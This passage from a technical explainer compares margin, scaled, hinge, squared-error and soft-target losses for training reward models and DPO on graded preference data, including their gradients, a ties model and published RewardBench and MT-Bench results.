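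The scaled loss, −m · log σ(Δ), puts the rating m outside the logarithm. Its gradient with respect to the reward gap Δ has magnitude m · σ(−Δ), so a weight of 3 triples the gradient of the plain Bradley–Terry loss at every gap, and the gradient still shrinks as the gap grows. Wang and colleagues, who proposed this loss, compare it to sampling pairs with stronger preferences more often. A weight of 0 removes a pair from training, so using Llama 2's values, which start at 0, as weights would discard every near-tie.

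Hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), pushes Δ up with a constant strength of 1 until Δ reaches the margin m, and doesn't push it any further. The margin mean squared error, (Δ − m)², has a push of 2(m − Δ), so it raises Δ when it is below m and lowers Δ when it is above m.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, set a target for the probability instead. They convert the difference m between two ratings into a target q = σ(γm), where the constant γ controls how quickly a larger difference turns into near-certainty. The loss is

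soft-target loss = −q · log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) · log σ(−Δ).

The negative gradient of this loss with respect to the reward gap Δ is q − σ(Δ). It is zero at Δ = γm and negative above that, so training shrinks gaps larger than γm. The plain Bradley–Terry loss is the special case q = 1, where the gradient approaches zero only as the gap goes to infinity.

The table compares the losses for m = 3 and γ = 1. A negative push narrows the gap. The last column gives the best gap when 90% of annotators prefer the same response and all of them report the same strength, with the implied probability in brackets.

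| Loss | Push at Δ = −1 | Push at Δ = 2 | Push at Δ = 4 | Best gap, 90% majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 2.20 (90%) |
| Margin | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 5.08 (99%) |
| Scaled | 2.193 | 0.358 | 0.054 | 2.20 (90%) |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 (95%) |
| Squared error | 8 | 2 | −2 | 2.40 (92%) |
| Soft target | 0.684 | 0.072 | −0.029 | 1.83 (86%) |

The scaled loss keeps the correct preference probability because the weight multiplies the loss terms for both the majority and dissenting labels, so it cancels out. Hinge loss makes the reward gap equal to the margin for any majority, so a 60/40 split and a 90/10 split get the same gap. Soft targets make the gap too small, while the margin loss makes it too large. A soft target already allows for some disagreement, so training on the dissenting labels as well counts that disagreement twice.

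The scaled loss no longer has this advantage when the two sides report different strengths. Suppose the majority rates its choice slightly better (1) and the minority rates its own much better (3). If the scaled loss uses these numbers as weights, the minority's response gets the higher score once the minority exceeds 25%. If the margin loss uses them as margins, the minority has to exceed about 43%. The scaled loss is therefore more sensitive to annotators who readily report strong preferences.

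### The margin as a threshold for ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added them by assuming that a judge names a winner only when the difference seems larger than a threshold c. The first response then wins with probability σ(Δ − c), loses with probability σ(−Δ − c), and ties otherwise. With c = 1 and Δ = 1, it wins 50% of the time, loses 12% and ties 38%.

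If c is the same for every pair, −log σ(Δ − c) is exactly the maximum-likelihood loss for an outright win. A constant margin therefore has a sound statistical interpretation, as long as training also includes the ties, with their own loss.

Llama 2's margin does not fit this reading, because it depends on the rating, which is part of what the annotator reports. Suppose the thresholds 0, 1, 2 and 3 separate the four ratings. Then σ(Δ − 2) is the probability of a rating of "better" or stronger. The probability of exactly "better" is σ(Δ − 2) − σ(Δ − 3), which peaks at a gap of 2.5. The margin loss omits the subtracted term, so it keeps widening the gap for "better" pairs beyond 2.5, where "significantly better" would be the more likely rating. It equals the negative log-likelihood of the exact rating only for the top rating, because no rating is stronger.

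### Margin and scaled losses on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs with preference strengths of 1, 2 or 3, which they used unchanged as margins or as weights. They repeated the comparison starting from a regression model they had trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4.

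Xie and colleagues tested the same three losses on much smaller models, using 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of open datasets. They set m to the difference between the two responses' ratings. Both teams evaluated their models on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Its overall score is the average accuracy across four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

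| Experiment | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 70B model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, from the regression model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Xie and colleagues, Gemma 2B | 72.25 | 71.23 | 72.53 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 75.24 | 74.15 | 74.84 |

The scaled loss scored 0.7 to 1.3 points higher than the margin loss in all four rows, and higher than the plain loss in three. The margin loss scored higher than the plain loss only in the second row, where training with the margin loss left the regression model's score at 93.0 and training with the plain loss lowered it slightly.

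In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the margin and plain losses tied at 91.5 overall but differed widely by category. The margin raised safety accuracy from 90.5 to 94.6 but lowered reasoning from 97.9 to 94.8 and hard chat from 80.3 to 78.5. It also lowered reasoning and hard chat in both of Xie and colleagues' experiments. This may be because the margin draws training towards more obvious contrasts, while many pairs in these categories have small but decisive differences. In Xie and colleagues' models, the scaled loss beat the plain loss on reasoning by 2.7 and 1.1 points.

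The differences in overall score are small and call for caution. Wang and colleagues tested up to four checkpoints from each training run and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. Selecting checkpoints on the benchmark itself inflates every score and can favor a loss whose results vary more. They also found 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark. When they removed these prompts and retrained the model that had scored 93.7, it scored 93.3. Their best reported score, 94.1, also depends on extrapolating the model's weights, which they tried only with the scaled loss.

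Xie and colleagues measured variation between random seeds only for the plain loss and a loss of their own. Over five seeds, the difference between those two had a standard error of 0.61 points, which implies a spread of roughly 1.4 points between single runs. A gap of about 1 point between the plain and margin losses could therefore be due to chance, although the gap is some evidence that the two models agree.

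Their own loss, NormBT, also weights pairs, but takes the weights from the model's internal representations. It gives more weight to pairs whose responses the model represents as similar, which offsets the small updates these pairs otherwise produce. It scored 73.57 with Gemma and 76.96 with Llama. Adding preference strength to the Gemma version lowered the score to 72.30 as a margin and 73.36 as a weight.

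In another experiment, Wang and colleagues derived preference pairs and their strengths from separate ratings of the two responses. Training on these pairs with the scaled loss, starting from the regression model, gave a result of 92.9, compared with 93.7 when annotators had compared the responses directly. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in almost half of cases. A margin computed by subtracting ratings would be 0 for all of these pairs.

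### Whether a margin can undo a correct ranking

Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin loss did worse because it can be high even when the ranking is correct, which could make the model "optimize away" from correct predictions. For example, if the preferred response's reward is 1 higher than the other's and the margin is 3, the loss is 2.127.

The push σ(m − Δ) is positive at every gap, so a small step along a pair's own gradient always widens that pair's gap. Any harm therefore has to come through the weights that all pairs share, because an update that widens one gap can narrow another.

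A margin makes this kind of interference more likely. Suppose the model ranks one pair correctly, with a gap of 1 and a strength of 3, and another wrongly, with a gap of −1 and a strength of 1. The plain loss pushes harder on the wrongly ranked pair (0.731 against 0.269), but the margin loss pushes equally on both (0.881).

But in this example, even the scaled loss pushes the correct pair harder than the wrong one (0.807 versus 0.731). Its advantage over the margin loss appears only at wider gaps. If the correct pair's gap is 3, for example, its push falls to 0.142 under the scaled loss but only to 0.5 under the margin loss. Wang and colleagues support their explanation with a table of loss values. Counting the pairs whose ranking flipped during training would test it more directly.

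They also expect the scaled loss to be more robust to labeling errors, because annotators are more likely to pick the wrong response when the difference is slight, and slight preferences get the least weight. But when an annotator mislabels a strong preference, the scaled loss can push the wrong way with a strength of up to 3, compared with at most 1 under the margin loss.

### Fixed margins and soft targets

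*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared eight losses on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and about 80,000 pairs. The plain loss had the highest RewardBench score, 93.8, while hinge loss scored 93.3 and margin mean squared error scored 92.3. The margin mean squared error did worst on ordinary chat, at 90.2 against 95.8 for the plain loss, but was slightly better on safety and reasoning.

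This result is weaker evidence against Llama 2's method than it may appear, because Liu and colleagues did not test −log σ(Δ − m). Their m is a parameter of the loss, not a rating of each pair, so they showed that forcing a certain gap did not help but did not test whether using preference strength would. The plain loss also led hinge loss by only 0.5 points, which is as much as its score rose when they removed about 3,000 training pairs whose prompts overlapped with the benchmark.

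Soft targets did better in Kim and colleagues' tests. They trained Gemma reward models on responses that GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 10. The average RewardBench score, which here includes a fifth category, rose from 63.6 to 65.7 for the 2B model and from 73.3 to 74.6 for the 7B model. Again there was a trade-off between categories, as the 7B model gained 5.3 points on hard chat but lost 6.1 on reasoning.

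Kim and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of several responses, which GPT-4 graded out of 10. With 16 responses to choose from, the plain 2B model scored slightly higher than the soft-target model, 5.15 to 5.07. With 256, the soft-target model scored higher, 5.28 to 5.16. The more responses there are, the more likely a reward model is to pick one that it overrates. The soft-target loss is lowest at a finite reward gap, which may have limited such errors. They did not compare soft targets with the margin loss, so it is unclear whether the ratings would have helped as much in a different loss.

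### A scaled loss under the name "margin"

The results in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) appear more favorable to margins. The paper compares a plain Bradley–Terry model with one labeled "w/ Margin" on role-play data, using Qwen2.5-7B. With the margin, the overall score rose from 63.5 to 64.2, and from 66.3 to 67.9 when the training data also included general preference pairs.

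However, the formula behind the "margin" result is −m · log σ(Δ), which is the scaled loss. Each response has the label good, normal or bad, and the weight m is 1 for two responses with the same label, 3 for neighboring labels, and 10 for a good response paired with a bad one. These results therefore support weighting the loss by preference strength, but they are not evidence for or against subtracting a margin.

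The weights follow an earlier reward model, INF-ORM. According to its Hugging Face model card, *INF Outcome Reward Model*, its developers had GPT-4o evaluate the difference between the two answers in each pair and stored the result in a column named "Magnitude", so the name "margin" seems to have come later. The name can confuse developers because TRL puts the values from its own `margin` column inside the logarithm. A developer who entered 1, 3 and 10 there would train with a different loss.

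The gains also come from a test that favors the weights, because three of the four measures in the overall score check whether the top or bottom response has the right quality label, and the same labels set the weights. The paper's ordinal model, which predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, scored 64.3 and 68.1 without using the labels. Changing the model's output therefore helped about as much as adding preference strength.

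### Margins in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, but it does have a reward gap. It defines a response's reward as

β · log(π / π_ref),

where π is the probability that the language model now gives the response, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the starting model, and β is a constant. With Δ as the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, the DPO loss is −log σ(Δ). Each of the losses above therefore has a DPO version.

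*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), or ODPO, is the closest counterpart to Llama 2's loss. It subtracts from Δ an offset that depends on how much better the preferred response is. SimPO subtracts the same margin from every pair, so it is closer to Rao and Kupper's fixed threshold. SimPO also replaces the DPO reward with the average log-probability per token, which removes the need for a reference model.

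*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses "margin" in another sense. It first trains a reward model to estimate the gap for each pair, then turns that estimate into a weight on the DPO loss. Pairs with small estimated gaps get more weight because the method treats them as hard examples that need more training. Wang and colleagues' scaled loss gives small-gap pairs less weight because it treats them as weak preferences.

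Kim and colleagues also applied soft targets to DPO. On Reddit data, where votes supplied the strengths, a 7B model trained this way scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The model scored 6.84 before training and 6.49 after plain DPO. Dropping pairs with small vote differences raised DPO's score to 7.08, so most of the gain may come from not treating near-ties as certain. On the data with GPT-4 ratings, the same kind of filtering made DPO worse, and soft targets raised its score only from 7.40 to 7.53. Softening every target by the same amount lowered the score to 7.12, which suggests that the differences between pairs mattered. Soft targets also reduced the expected calibration error on existing human preference data from 0.198 to 0.097.

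In HelpSteer2-Preference, the choice of DPO loss made little difference. Wang and colleagues' models scored 8.66 on MT-Bench with plain DPO, 8.58 with a margin and 8.74 with scaling. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the scores in the same order were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with uncertainty of almost 3 points either way. All three were below the starting model's 55.7.

The margin may have made so little difference partly because the best margin run used β = 0.001. DPO starts with every gap at 0, and at this β a gap of 1 requires the log-probability ratios of the two responses to move 1,000 apart, which is unlikely in a short training run. The pushes for strengths of 1, 2 and 3 would then stay near their starting values of 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953. The margin would therefore have worked as a mild weight, giving the strongest preferences only 1.3 times the push of the weakest, compared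 with 3 times under the scaled loss.
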